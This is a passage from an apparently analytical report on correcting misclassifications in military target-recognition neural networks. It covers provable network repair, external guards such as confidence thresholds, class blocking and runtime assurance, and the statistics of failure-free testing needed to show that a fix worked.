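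These results are excellent and look close to a narrow patch, but 290 violations remain, so the repaired network still breaks the property as Katz and colleagues stated it. The guarantee covers only ten slices of a five-dimensional range, a tiny part of it. The rest of the evidence comes from samples, as it would for any retrained network.

Zero drawdown may not carry over to other networks either. Fu and Li applied Sotoudeh and Thakur's method to a simplified collision-avoidance network with three inputs, and its accuracy fell from 97.9% to 85.6%. They were promoting a rival method, but they ran the published code and reported results for two layers, of which 85.6% was the better.

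### Patches that act in one place

Fu and Li object to the earlier methods because a small change to the weights can cause a large change in behaviour. Altering even one weight can affect the output for every input. They illustrate this with a digit classifier that its developers had trained to give assigned labels to some secret images, as proof of ownership. Another team had removed these labels with the smallest possible changes to the weights of the last layer. Removing one label lowered the classifier's accuracy on ordinary digits from 96.8% to 87.5%, and removing 25 lowered it to 6.7%, which is worse than guessing.

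Their own method, REASSURE, doesn't alter the original weights. It finds the linear region that contains the faulty input and adds the output of a small patch network, *h*, to the output of the original:

$$h(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(p(x) + K g(x) - K\big) - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(-p(x) + K g(x) - K\big)$$

The function *p* is the smallest linear correction that makes the output acceptable throughout the region, and a linear programme finds it. *g* equals 1 inside the region and drops steeply to 0 just outside, and *K* is a number at least as large as any value of *p*. Inside the region the *K* terms cancel, so *h* equals *p*. Where *g* is 0, both brackets are zero or negative, so *h* is 0 and the network's output is unchanged.

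In one example, a network with two inputs should return a number between 0 and 2, but returns 2.6 when both inputs are 0.9. The calculated correction subtracts half the sum of the inputs, which is 0.9 here, so the output becomes 1.7.

Fu and Li prove that if *g* drops steeply enough, the patch changes nothing in linear regions that don't touch the repaired one. In regions that do touch it, outputs can change in a thin strip along the border, but any region that met the stated property before the patch still meets it. One patch also can't undo another. These guarantees are much stronger than a low negative flip rate, and they make this kind of patch the closest equivalent to changing a single line of a program.

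Fu and Li tested their repair on a three-input collision-avoidance network that must advise a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. They found all 87 linear regions in which the network violated this property and patched them in about two and a half seconds. The repair covered the property's whole input range, whereas the ACAS Xu repair covered only slices. Accuracy fell by 0.1 percentage points, and the network still handled intruders from the right correctly in all 79 regions where it had done so before.

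Each patch needed about 66 new parameters on average, so 87 patches add roughly 5,700, nearly twice as many as the original network had. A weapon patched this way for twenty years would carry a long list of exceptions, much as old hand-written software does.

For images, a linear region is usually tiny. An image-recognition network has so many units that a slight change in the light will switch some of them, and the next video frame of the same tractor then lies outside the patch. Fu and Li's results with handwritten digits suggest that such a patch generalises very little. They repaired up to 100 misclassified digits from the same 10,000-image test set used to measure accuracy. Accuracy rose from 98.0% to 98.1% with 10 repairs, 98.2% with 20, 98.5% with 50 and 99.0% with 100, as expected if the patches corrected practically nothing but the listed digits. Retraining with 20 of the digits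 raised accuracy to 98.4%, so it corrected about 20 others as well.

A patch that fixes one photograph of one tractor would be perfectly narrow and nearly useless.

Fu and Li can extend a patch to more photographs by attaching it near the end of the network, where its input is features the network has computed rather than pixels. Photographs with similar features then share the repair. The patch is also much smaller. For their AlexNet, which has about 60 million parameters, it added some 500,000 parameters on average, compared with around 500 million for a patch starting from the pixels. But the guarantee then applies to features, and two pictures that look quite different to a person may have similar features. After 50 repairs, the network's accuracy had fallen from 83.1% to 81.3%.

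The patch reduced accuracy slightly more than retraining with the old data did, but it moved the network's outputs on ordinary photographs by an average of only 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.50 for retraining. Retraining would therefore disrupt an existing confidence threshold much more than the patch would.

### Describing the error in numbers

Collision avoidance suits provable repair because its inputs are quantities people understand, such as distance, direction and speed. In the usual form of a property, given in *Prophecy* (2025), the output satisfies condition B for all inputs that satisfy condition A. For collision avoidance, an engineer can write condition A as a few ranges of these quantities, and a pilot can check whether the ranges make sense.

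A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers. Engineers need a neural network to find tractors because no set of ranges on these numbers picks them out. They can instead specify particular images, images that differ from those by small changes in the pixels, or blends of two images, such as those along the lines from clear to foggy digits. These blends don't fully reproduce real fog, which hides distant objects more than near ones.

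Raw radar returns have the same problem, because the signal from an aircraft changes with its angle, the weather and any jamming. A network that received processed tracks would be a better candidate. If its inputs were speed, altitude, rate of descent and direction, an engineer could require that it never label an object below 300 metres per second an anti-radiation missile, and repair it much as Fu and Li repaired their collision-avoidance network. But the engineer could also write that condition as a rule outside the network.

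Another approach is to state the property in terms of the network's own features. *Prophecy* finds patterns of active units that occur with correct answers, and a related tool, NNrepair, uses these patterns to define correct behaviour when it repairs a layer. The engineer therefore doesn't have to describe a tractor in pixels. However, the features come from a network that has mistaken a tractor for a launcher, and if those features caused the error, they are a poor basis for the repair.

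Work since 2025 has not removed these obstacles. *PRUNE* (2025) still defines a successful repair partly by a list of faulty inputs that must all be corrected, and describes faults as harder to locate in a network than in an ordinary program. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) gives up the guarantee and counts a repair as successful if a measure of the fault falls below a chosen threshold and accuracy on ordinary data drops by no more than a set tolerance. Like drawdown, that tolerance lets newly corrected images offset broken ones.

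There are theoretical reasons to expect slow progress. Verifying a network means determining whether any input breaks the property. Repairing it means determining whether some change to a limited number of weights would leave no such input, so each candidate change must itself be verified. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) places repair in classes of problems that computer scientists believe are harder than ordinary verification, and conjectures that it is among the hardest in them. It also describes how practical tools search over continuous weights and then round the result. Rounding changes the network again, so the developer of a drone that stores its weights in low precision would have to verify the rounded version.

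Fu and Li repaired listed images in a network with 60 million parameters in 2021, and YOLOv8 Nano, the detector from the Scaleout drone test, has only about 3 million, so size is not the main barrier to this kind of repair. But YOLOv8 normally uses units with a smooth response instead of ReLU, which Sotoudeh and Thakur's method for single images allows but their method for whole regions and Fu and Li's patches do not. Guarantees over a whole range of inputs come from networks with a few thousand parameters and a handful of input variables, and it is not clear that any method from 2025 or 2026 can provide one for a network the size of AlexNet.

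### Compared with changing a threshold

When an engineer raises the speed threshold in a hand-written rule, the change applies to every track with the fault, including unrecorded ones, and the engineer can say exactly which tracks it affects. Methods for correcting neural networks usually offer only one of these advantages.

Retraining with distillation or protected margins can correct errors on tractors that nobody photographed, but the engineer can find out which other cases changed only by testing. In the closest experiments, between 3% and 7% of other cases became wrong. Sotoudeh and Thakur's repair is certain to correct the listed images and usually does less damage than fine-tuning, but it can also change the answer for any other image. Fu and Li's patch, attached at the input, is at least as narrow as the threshold change. However, its boundary depends on the network's internal switching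 rather than on any feature of tractors, so nobody could tell a crew in useful terms what the patch covers.

Their collision-avoidance network was the only one in which the correction removed every violation in a stated range and disturbed almost nothing else. This was possible because the network's three inputs were physical quantities, like the speed in the threshold rule. If a network takes images as input, an engineer who has corrected its error on the tractor would still have to retest it on the launchers, lorries and ambulances.

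## Can the correction be placed around the network instead?

The correction can often be placed around the network, and this is usually the quickest option. A guard is a hand-written rule outside the network that can block or delay what the network recommends. If a drone's network labels tractors as rocket launchers, its owner can forbid strikes near farms or require confirmation from a second sensor, without changing the network's weights. The network's labels stay the same, so the correction causes no negative flips. Engineers can also run the rule over recorded engagements and count the ones it would have stopped.

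But a guard can only prevent engagements, so it can't find a launcher that the network missed. It also needs some way to tell a bad engagement from a good one.

### Raising the confidence threshold

The simplest guard needs no new equipment. The network gives a confidence with each label, and the weapon ignores any label below a chosen threshold. In this invented example, a network examines 100 rocket launchers and 900 civilian vehicles:

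| Threshold | Launchers engaged | Launchers missed | Civilian vehicles engaged | Share of engagements that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95 | 5 | 45 | 32% |
| 80% | 88 | 12 | 18 | 17% |
| 90% | 80 | 20 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 55 | 45 | 4 | 7% |

Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% spares 36 civilian vehicles and loses 15 launchers, a trade most commanders would probably accept. Raising it to 99% spares only five more vehicles and loses another 25 launchers. Four civilian vehicles still score above 99%. If these are the tractors with folded sprayers that prompted the correction, the higher threshold has made the weapon much less useful without removing the error.

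The result also depends on where the weapon operates. Suppose a weapon using the same network, set at 90%, flies over an area with 10 launchers and 990 civilian vehicles. It would engage about eight launchers and ten civilian vehicles, so more than half of its strikes would be on civilian vehicles.

Calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, makes the threshold easier to interpret. Many networks are overconfident, and a common remedy, temperature scaling, divides all the scores by a constant *T* before converting them to confidences. With two classes and a margin *m* between their scores, the confidence is

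$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m/T}}$$

Raising *T* from 1 to 2 lowers the confidence for a margin of 4 from 98% to 88%, both for the tractor and for every launcher with that margin. The objects stay in the same order, so no threshold separates them better than before. A commander can use calibration to judge the risk a threshold carries, but only under conditions like those in which engineers measured it, as D'Amour and colleagues found with a new camera.

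### Objects the network never learned

A threshold works against unfamiliar objects only if the network gives them low confidence. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, describes this as a common assumption and notes that a network can give high confidence to some images that belong to none of its classes.

This happens because the usual confidence formula compares the classes only with one another. Suppose a network trained to recognise launchers, tanks and lorries gives the tractor scores of 6, 1 and 1. The formula turns these into 99% confidence that the tractor is a launcher. A real launcher might typically score 12, but the formula does not compare the tractor's score with that.

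A detector of unfamiliar inputs could flag 6 as low for a launcher. Or it could compare the object's features in the network's later layers with those of the launchers the network was trained on, and reject the object if they are too far apart. The survey reports that a method of the second kind rejected many unknown and deliberately misleading images.

These detectors also have a threshold, with the same kind of trade-off. *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy for Open-Set Test-time Adaptation* (2026) measured it in networks that adjust themselves to the images they receive. The known images were degraded pictures of animals and vehicles, and the unknown ones degraded pictures of house numbers. One network labelled 85.49% of the known images correctly when the threshold was set for them alone. At the threshold that best balanced the two groups, it rejected 78.50%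 of the house numbers but handled only 66.08% of the known images correctly. A different measure of confidence gave 66.51% and 72.25%. The experimenters had to adapt the method to their setting and say that it might do better with other networks. Still, this was an easy version of the problem, because a person would never mistake a house number for an animal or a vehicle.

Unknown objects that resemble a known class, such as a tractor with a folded sprayer, are harder to detect. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) concludes that high confidence does not show there is enough evidence to accept a label, which undermines any guard based on a single score. Detectors of unfamiliar inputs are therefore likely to help most with objects that look nothing like a target, and least with the look-alikes that cause many of the mistakes.

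Finding objects in a scene adds another way to fail. According to *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), developers usually choose an object detector's threshold to get the best results on the classes it was trained to detect. An unknown object may pass that threshold under a wrong label, or the detector may miss it. If the detector misses an ambulance parked beside a tank, a rule against striking near ambulances will not stop the strike.

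### Blocking a class

The best-known example of a blocked class is in Google Photos. In 2015 the software developer Jacky Alciné found that the app had labelled pictures of him and a friend, who are both Black, as gorillas. Google stopped the app from using the label and promised longer-term fixes.

WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) tested the app on 40,000 images and found that searches for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" returned nothing, though "baboon" and "orangutan" still worked. The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023) found that searches for baboons and orangutans now failed too. A Google spokesman confirmed that the company prevented the app from labelling anything as a monkey or ape because the benefit did not outweigh the risk of harm. So the block had lasted at least eight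 years and had widened. Museum of Failure's *Google Photos*, an undated exhibit page, says the block was still there nearly a decade later, but describes no test.

Google's block removed the offensive label at once and inconvenienced few users, because few people search for apes in their photos. But former employees told The New York Times that the error arose because the training data had too few pictures of Black people, and a block doesn't change the training data. Years later, Google's Nest security camera mistook some Black people for animals in internal tests, and the company had to fix that product separately. Vicente Ordóñez, who studies computer vision, speculated that Google could by then tell apes from people, but nobody outside the company could check because the block kept the app from returning an answer.

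How much military usefulness a weapon loses when a class is blocked depends on the class. If the owner blocks "rocket launcher", the drone stops attacking launchers, and attacking them may be the reason for having it. Blocking a rare class of little military value would be a much smaller loss. Engineers also have to block the engagement itself, because if they only delete "rocket launcher" from the list, the system will use the class with the next-highest score, and the drone may attack the tractor as a tank.

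### Checks that do not rely on the network

A second sensor helps only to the extent that it fails in different cases from the first. Suppose a camera network accepts one tractor in 20 as a launcher and a radar check accepts one in 10. If the errors are unrelated, both accept one tractor in 200. If the long folded boom misleads both, they could both accept as many as one in 20, and the second sensor would add nothing. A second copy of the same network is the extreme case, because it has the same faults. *GURU* (2026) cites experience with nuclear plant controls, where the main worry is software faults shared by identical copies and the established defence is to use different designs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends the same defence for learned components, using different algorithms or different kinds of sensor.

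IFF is a second sensor that works well only as a reason to hold fire, when an aircraft returns a valid reply. Checks on the IFF equipment can mislead too. A British missile unit that regularly tested the IFF of departing aircraft had logged no fault on the Tornado, yet the Ministry of Defence found no firm evidence that the aircraft responded to any query during its mission. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the other Tornado in the pair had a working IFF, and a crew who knew this would have been more likely to override the computer. Engineers could add a rule to hold fire on any track flying with an identified friend, but an enemy who learned of the rule could try to exploit it by flying close to a returning aircraft.

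Limits on area and time are the most common guards for weapons that fly out of contact. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes target-recognition systems in which operators define the types of target and a "kill box", the area where the weapon may strike. This area limit applies whatever label the network produces, but it works only if the drone can determine its position, and satellite navigation is often jammed near the front. It also doesn't protect people inside the box, as the three deaths at the Zaporizhzhia petrol station showed.

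A firing delay works if the evidence will change while the weapon waits, as the Tornado's track probably would have. A parked tractor looks much the same after ten seconds, so a network that mislabels it once will probably do so on every frame. The drone would have to use the delay to look from another angle. Waiting also lets a real missile get closer. In ten seconds, an anti-radiation missile at 600 metres per second travels 6 kilometres, and a Scud at the speed GAO gives travels almost 17.

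Crew approval is the most flexible guard, since a person can use information that nobody thought to put in a rule. It is also the hardest to rate. Hawley thinks people are very poor at watching an automated system for long periods and stepping in at the right moment, and that it is unreasonable to expect them to do so reliably. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis and shows that organisations can use similar tools in very different ways. The strength of this guard therefore varies with training and policy, even when the equipment is the same.

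ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy paper that calls on Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions, argues that AI models are most fragile, and operators most inclined to over-trust them, when events move fast or communications fail, which is also when militaries most need autonomy. If so, human approval would be least reliable in the conditions where it is most needed.

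### A simple component that overrides a complex one

Aviation engineers have turned the idea of a guard into a general design called runtime assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a primary controller, which may be a person or a neural network, and a monitor that checks whether its commands would lead to danger. If they would, a simpler backup controller takes over or modifies the commands. In one version, the Simplex architecture, the monitor switches control to a backup that engineers have verified.

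The US Air Force has used such a system on F-16s since 2014. When the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 and 13. Both organisations are promoting the system, and neither page lists any failures.

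The monitor has to act before the limit, while the backup can still work. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate this with an object heading straight for a barrier. If its speed is *v*, its distance from the barrier is *d* and its greatest possible braking is *a*, it is safe only while

$$d \ge \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A hypothetical drone flying at 40 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 100 metres to stop. If it is still heading for the edge of its permitted area at that speed from 60 metres away, no guard can brake it in time to keep it inside. A similar limit applies after a launch. Patriot's operators can abort a missile in flight, so a check made after launch is still useful, but only while there is time to act on it.

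Runtime assurance has a large advantage when a network is retrained often. If the monitor and backup guarantee safety for any command they receive, engineers do not have to verify them again when the network changes. This is true of a kill box, but a confidence threshold has to be checked again because a retrained network may assign quite different confidences to the same objects.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports flight tests of a gentler override on a modified F-16. The software mixes the pilot's commands with those of a backup manoeuvre, a level turn away from the boundary. A number λ sets the mix, from 0, where the pilot has full control, to 1, where the backup does. Over five flights in September 2024, the pilot tried to break limits on altitude, area and g-force in 14 test scenarios. The software kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700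 feet in one test and prevented it from crossing a boundary in others. The aircraft exceeded its g-force limits by fractions of a g because it did not respond exactly as the simplified model predicted. The software can also supervise an AI pilot, but a human flew these tests.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends this kind of design because realistic systems with learned parts still cannot be completely verified. It treats runtime assurance as an addition to testing, as do Hobbs and colleagues, who warn that the primary controller must still deserve some confidence on its own. Extra components also cost money and can fail.

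### Whether the guard has anything to go on

Auto GCAS can work because an aircraft can measure its height and speed, and because hitting the ground is always bad. No instrument measures whether a vehicle is a rocket launcher. If a simple rule could reliably tell launchers from tractors, engineers would have used it to choose targets and would never have needed a network. This objection implies that a guard is available mainly where it isn't needed. It has some support, since *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that earlier work on runtime assurance focused mainly on the safety of the vehicle itself, such as avoiding collisions.

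The objection holds when a guard has to identify objects, but often it doesn't have to, because it can use facts that the network never receives. A camera image does not show that the vehicle is two kilometres from a village, that a ceasefire began at noon, or that friendly aircraft use this route to return to base.

Even a crude rule of this kind can work better than a higher threshold. In the invented example, with the threshold at 90%, the network engaged 80 launchers and nine civilian vehicles. Suppose that a tenth of those launchers and four fifths of those civilian vehicles were close to villages. A rule against strikes near villages would have prevented those strikes, leaving 72 launchers and about two civilian vehicles engaged. Raising the threshold to 99% left 55 launchers and four civilian vehicles, which is worse on both counts.

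The Tornado case supports this reply, because a rule against firing on tracks that followed the published return procedure could have protected the aircraft even if the system was no better at recognising aircraft.

A limit on target type is independent of the network only if something else identifies the type. Emissions can identify a radar, for example, and speed and path can identify a ballistic missile. But if the owner allows strikes only on "tanks" and the network decides what a tank is, the limit is subject to the network's mistakes.

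The reply is weakest where the enemy can choose his position. Once he notices that drones never strike near villages, he will park launchers there, and the share that the rule protects will rise well above a tenth. The reply also fails where soldiers and civilians use the same roads at the same hours. In those places the owner has to improve the network, have a person approve each strike, or accept that the weapon is unsuitable there.

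### Giving up automatic fire under missile attack

Guards do less harm when a weapon can wait to fire. A drone that passes up a doubtful target can usually look for another, but an air defence battery may lose what it is defending if it doesn't fire at a real missile. Hawley criticises Patriot, but he thinks a high level of automation is clearly necessary against a saturation attack, in which many ballistic missiles arrive together. Operators who have to approve each shot could be overwhelmed. He also warns of crews who trust the system too little and hold it back when it should fire.

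Suppose, hypothetically, that 20 missiles arrive within a minute, the crew needs ten seconds to approve each shot, and each interceptor has an 80% chance of success. The crew can approve six shots, so about 15 missiles get through. In automatic mode, with enough interceptors, only about four get through. If ten friendly aircraft are within range and each has a 1% risk of being shot down by mistake, automatic fire shoots down an average of 0.1 friendly aircraft and stops 11 more missiles, so most commanders would choose it.

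If no missiles come, the calculation favors requiring approval instead. Over 10,000 friendly flights, each with a 0.01% risk of being shot down, a battery left in automatic mode would shoot down one aircraft on average, with no benefit. Requiring approval all the time therefore makes sense in a quiet month but could be disastrous during a large attack.

The better guard would allow automatic fire only under stated conditions: the track moves like a ballistic missile, a second sensor confirms it, and friendly aircraft have been told to keep clear. The second condition might have saved the F-18, because a false track caused by interference at one radar may not appear on another sensor. But somebody would still have to switch between the two regimes under pressure, and the F-18 was lost when an officer misunderstood the effect of such a switch. Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly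 all or nothing, with few points where operators can influence it. Adding these conditions would mean patching the engagement logic itself and testing that patch as carefully as any other.

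## How much failure-free testing would show that a correction worked?

Testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a thousand trials. They would need about 61,400 flights without a failure to rule out the rate at which Patriot shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, which is 1.5 times as many flights as the coalition flew in the whole campaign. Fewer trials can be enough if there are good reasons to trust the correction, and engineers usually have better reasons after a traceable patch than after retraining a network.

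### The zero-failure formula

Suppose a weapon fails with the same probability *p* on every trial, whatever happened on the others. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. Testers who want confidence *C* choose *n* so that a weapon this bad would have only a 1 − *C* chance of passing:

$$(1-p)^n = 1-C \quad\Rightarrow\quad n=\frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

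At 95% confidence the numerator is about −3, and for small *p* the denominator is about −*p*, so *n* ≈ 3/*p*.

| Failure rate to exclude | Trials at 95% confidence | Trials at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |

The 95% is the chance that a weapon that fails on average once in 1,000 trials would fail the 2,995-trial test. Passing does not make a weapon 95% likely to be more reliable than that. If nearly all the weapons that reach the test have that failure rate, most of those that pass will have it too.

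### The 2003 campaign as a test

Two shootdowns in about 41,000 sorties is a rate of one in 20,500. Ruling out that rate at 95% confidence would take about 61,400 comparable sorties without a shootdown. Another 41,000 without one would not be enough, because an uncorrected Patriot would have about a 14% chance of the same result.

The old rate is uncertain, because two events in 41,000 flights are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 5,700 to one in 170,000. The Defense Science Board counted the sorties over 30 days, and for roughly the second half of that period the batteries could not fire without the Air Force's permission. If only half the flights were at risk, the old rate was one in 10,250 and the test would need only about 30,700 flights. But narrower criteria for anti-radiation missiles could have prevented only the Tornado shootdown, and ruling out a rate of one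 shootdown in 41,000 flights would take about 123,000 flights.

The Board's remark that friendly observations ran into the millions follows from multiplying 41,000 flights by 60 fire units, which gives 2.46 million possible encounters. On this count, the old rate was one failure in 1.23 million encounters, and ruling it out would take about 3.7 million encounters without a failure. That is still one and a half campaigns, so counting encounters instead of flights doesn't change how much flying is needed.

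Ruling out the old rate would show only that Patriot had become safer for friendly aircraft, not by how much. Showing a tenfold improvement would take about 614,000 failure-free flights, or 15 campaigns.

These flights would also provide little evidence of how well the system stops missiles. The Board put the ratio of friendly aircraft to enemy missiles at 4,000 to one, so 61,400 realistic flights would include only about 15 missiles. Even if the system stopped all 15, testers could rule out only miss rates above 18%, so they need a separate and much larger set of missile trials.

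Nobody will fly 61,400 sorties past a battery to test a patch, but a simulator can run that many. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible. They say the doubt then moves to whether the simulation is right and whether the testers can reliably tell a correct result from a failure. The Army's Patriot simulators did not model IFF, so a million clean runs on them would not have covered the Tornado's failed transponder. (Where realistic test cases can come from is a separate problem.)

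### Testing again after a failure

If a weapon fails its test and engineers fix the fault, the natural rule is to restart the count of failure-free trials from zero. This leaves out the failure as well as the successful trials before it, so the rule may be less strict than it seems.

Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, studied this problem for the shutdown system of a nuclear reactor, which had to fail on fewer than one demand in 1,000. They started by treating every failure rate as equally plausible and then worked out how many further demands the system should handle perfectly after one failure, to reach 99% confidence:

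| Demand on which the first test failed | Further failure-free demands needed |
|---|---|
| 1st | 6,634 |
| 1,000th | 5,635 |
| 2,033rd | 4,602 |
| 4,602nd | 2,033 |

Each pair of numbers adds up to 6,635 because, on this calculation, one failure in 6,635 demands is equally good evidence whenever the failure occurs. Restarting with the original 4,602 would therefore be too lenient after an early failure, while after a late one some of the earlier testing still counts.

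Littlewood and Wright cautiously do not assume that the fix removed the fault, but they explicitly assume that it added no new one. That second assumption is questionable for a patch and very hard to defend for a retrained network.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warned that the harm from a bad fix has no upper limit. They thought the only way to become confident in a fix was to run the software for a long time without seeing the fix cause a failure. They cited data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Removing one such fault barely changes the total failure rate, and in some large systems a fix eventually became as likely to make the system worse as better.

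They also give a simple rule for what a clean record is worth. If an assessor knows nothing else about the software, and it has run for a time *t*₀ without failing, the chance that it runs for a further time *t* is

$$R(t)=\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

So after any failure-free period, the chance of another equally long one is 50%. The same rule is approximately true for numbers of flights. A Patriot that had passed the 61,400-flight test would have about a 60% chance of getting through another 41,000 flights without shooting down an aircraft. Most pilots would probably expect a higher chance from a weapon that had passed a test at "95% confidence".

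### How much of the earlier evidence survives

The 60% figure applies to an assessor with no other knowledge. The owner of a corrected weapon usually knows more, including the weapon's record before the correction.

After a traceable patch, part of that record carries over directly. The invented patch raised a speed threshold from 200 to 300 metres per second, and 480 friendly aircraft in an archive had flown within the affected range. Suppose the archive holds 60,000 friendly flights in all. If the change-impact analysis is right, the patched software treats the other 59,520 exactly as before, so testers need new results only for the 480. If the software handles all 480 correctly, testers can exclude a failure rate above about one in 160 within the range. These flights make up 0.8% of the archive, so failures in that range would affect at most about one flight in 20,000 overall. Testing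 all 60,000 flights without a failure would give the same overall limit.

Testers should still rerun the whole archive, because it takes little effort and the analysis may have missed something. The analysis matters more for evidence that nobody can rerun, such as live firings or years of unrecorded service.

The retrained network may handle any of the 60,000 flights differently. Engineers can replay the recordings, but they have to collect the unrecorded evidence again or argue that it still applies.

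IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, accepts past use as evidence only if the system and the conditions of use are identical, so even a small change to the system rules that evidence out. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, think this discards too much evidence, since a small change rarely makes a system drastically less reliable. They consider a new version that is identical to the old one except that engineers have removed known defects. An assessor can be fairly confident that the new version is no less reliable than the old one, and the degree of confidence should depend on how often similar fixes have made systems less reliable.

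Quantifying this is harder than it looks. In one of their examples, a self-driving car moves from one city to another, which their mathematics treats like a change of version. Safe miles in the first city reduced the miles needed in the second, sometimes to zero. But when the record in the first city became extremely long, the miles needed in the second rose again without limit. This happened because the assessor had never ruled out that the car might be dangerous in the second city precisely if it was excellent in the first, and after a very long safe record, that possibility was the main remaining concern.

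Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, found that a seemingly cautious way of assessing a new system can be too optimistic. The assessor is certain that the new system is at least as reliable as the old one, and so uses what is known about the old one as the starting point for judging the new. In one of their cases, the old system failed about once in 1,000 demands on average, with considerable uncertainty. After 10,000 failure-free demands on the new system, this method gives an expected failure rate of about one in 12,100, but the worst case that fits the assessor's beliefs is about one in 7,200.

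A test easily catches a very bad system but often misses a moderately bad one. Even if the corrected system is better than the old one, it may have improved only from very bad to moderately bad, and so pass the test.

Failure-free testing shows much less when it is not certain that the new system is no worse than the old one. In a similar case with 90% confidence that it was no worse, 100,000 failure-free demands left a worst-case expected failure rate of about one in 7,400, and no amount of further testing could bring it below one in 9,500.

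### Adding reasons to the test results

These results come from conservative Bayesian inference. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor states how plausible each possible failure rate is before testing, then updates those plausibilities with the test results. Few people can honestly give that much detail. In the conservative version, the assessor states one or two beliefs they can defend, and the calculation uses the least favourable set of plausibilities consistent with them.

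Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, apply it to self-driving cars. The assessor states a confidence θ that the failure rate is at or below an ambitious goal ε. After *n* failure-free trials, the confidence that the rate is no worse than a required limit *p* is at least

$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

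In this worst case, a good system only just meets the goal, and a bad one only just misses the limit, which makes it as hard as possible to catch. Setting the expression equal to *C* and solving for *n* gives

$$n=\ln\frac{C(1-\theta)}{(1-C)\,\theta}\Big/\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-p}$$

For Patriot, let the limit be the old rate of one in 20,500, and suppose engineers aimed to make the corrected system 100 times better, at one in 2.05 million. At *C* = 95%, the number of failure-free flights depends heavily on how much they trusted the correction before the test:

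| Confidence before testing that the goal was met | Failure-free flights needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 15,500 |
| 80% | 32,300 |
| 50% | 61,000 |
| 10% | 106,500 |

At 50% prior confidence, the result is close to the 61,400 flights given by the zero-failure formula. Strong prior confidence cuts the test by three quarters, and weak confidence makes it considerably longer. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for deaths per mile driven. Showing that a car was as safe as a human driver required 275 million miles by the classical formula, 69 million with 90% prior confidence and 476 million with 10%.

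The result therefore depends on whether the assessor can justify the 90% confidence. For a patch, the assessor would cite the traced code, the known cause and the record of similar patches. If faulty fixes are as common in weapons as in the operating systems that Yin and colleagues studied, where at least 15% to 24% of fixes were wrong, 90% is already optimistic. The assessor also needs to be 90% confident in the whole system, not only in the fix.

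The case is weaker for a retrained network. Zhao and colleagues point out that engineers still cannot prove a learned system's design correct, and that changing the system during testing undermines the assumption of a constant failure rate. They suggest basing prior confidence on simple safety mechanisms outside the learned part. Evidence for a mechanism such as a kill box still applies after retraining. Even so, *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that each software version of a self-driving car needs some new road testing.

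The formula also cannot support a claim that the failure rate is lower than the goal ε, however long the test runs, because the assessor has given no reason to believe in a lower rate. A newer paper, *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025), calculates the worst-case probability that software will run without failing in future, which is closer to what a commander wants to know before a campaign.

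### Running both networks on the same cases

Engineers can also compare the retrained network with the old one by running both on the same recorded cases and counting negative flips. A negative flip can occur only where the two networks disagree, so if they label 600 of 30,000 images differently, people have to establish the correct labels for only those 600.

If none of the 30,000 cases is a negative flip, the zero-failure formula puts the negative flip rate below about one in 10,000 at 95% confidence. A single flip would weaken the bound to about one in 6,300. The retrained network's failure rate cannot exceed the old network's failure rate plus the negative flip rate, so the old network's record still helps bound the retrained network's failure rate.

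A limit of one in 10,000 may not be low enough for negative flips, which are cases the old network got right and the new one gets wrong. If the old network failed once in 20,500 cases, the upper limit on its replacement's failure rate would be about one in 6,700, roughly three times the old rate. To keep the possible increase to a tenth of the old rate, engineers would need to run about 614,000 cases through both networks without a negative flip.

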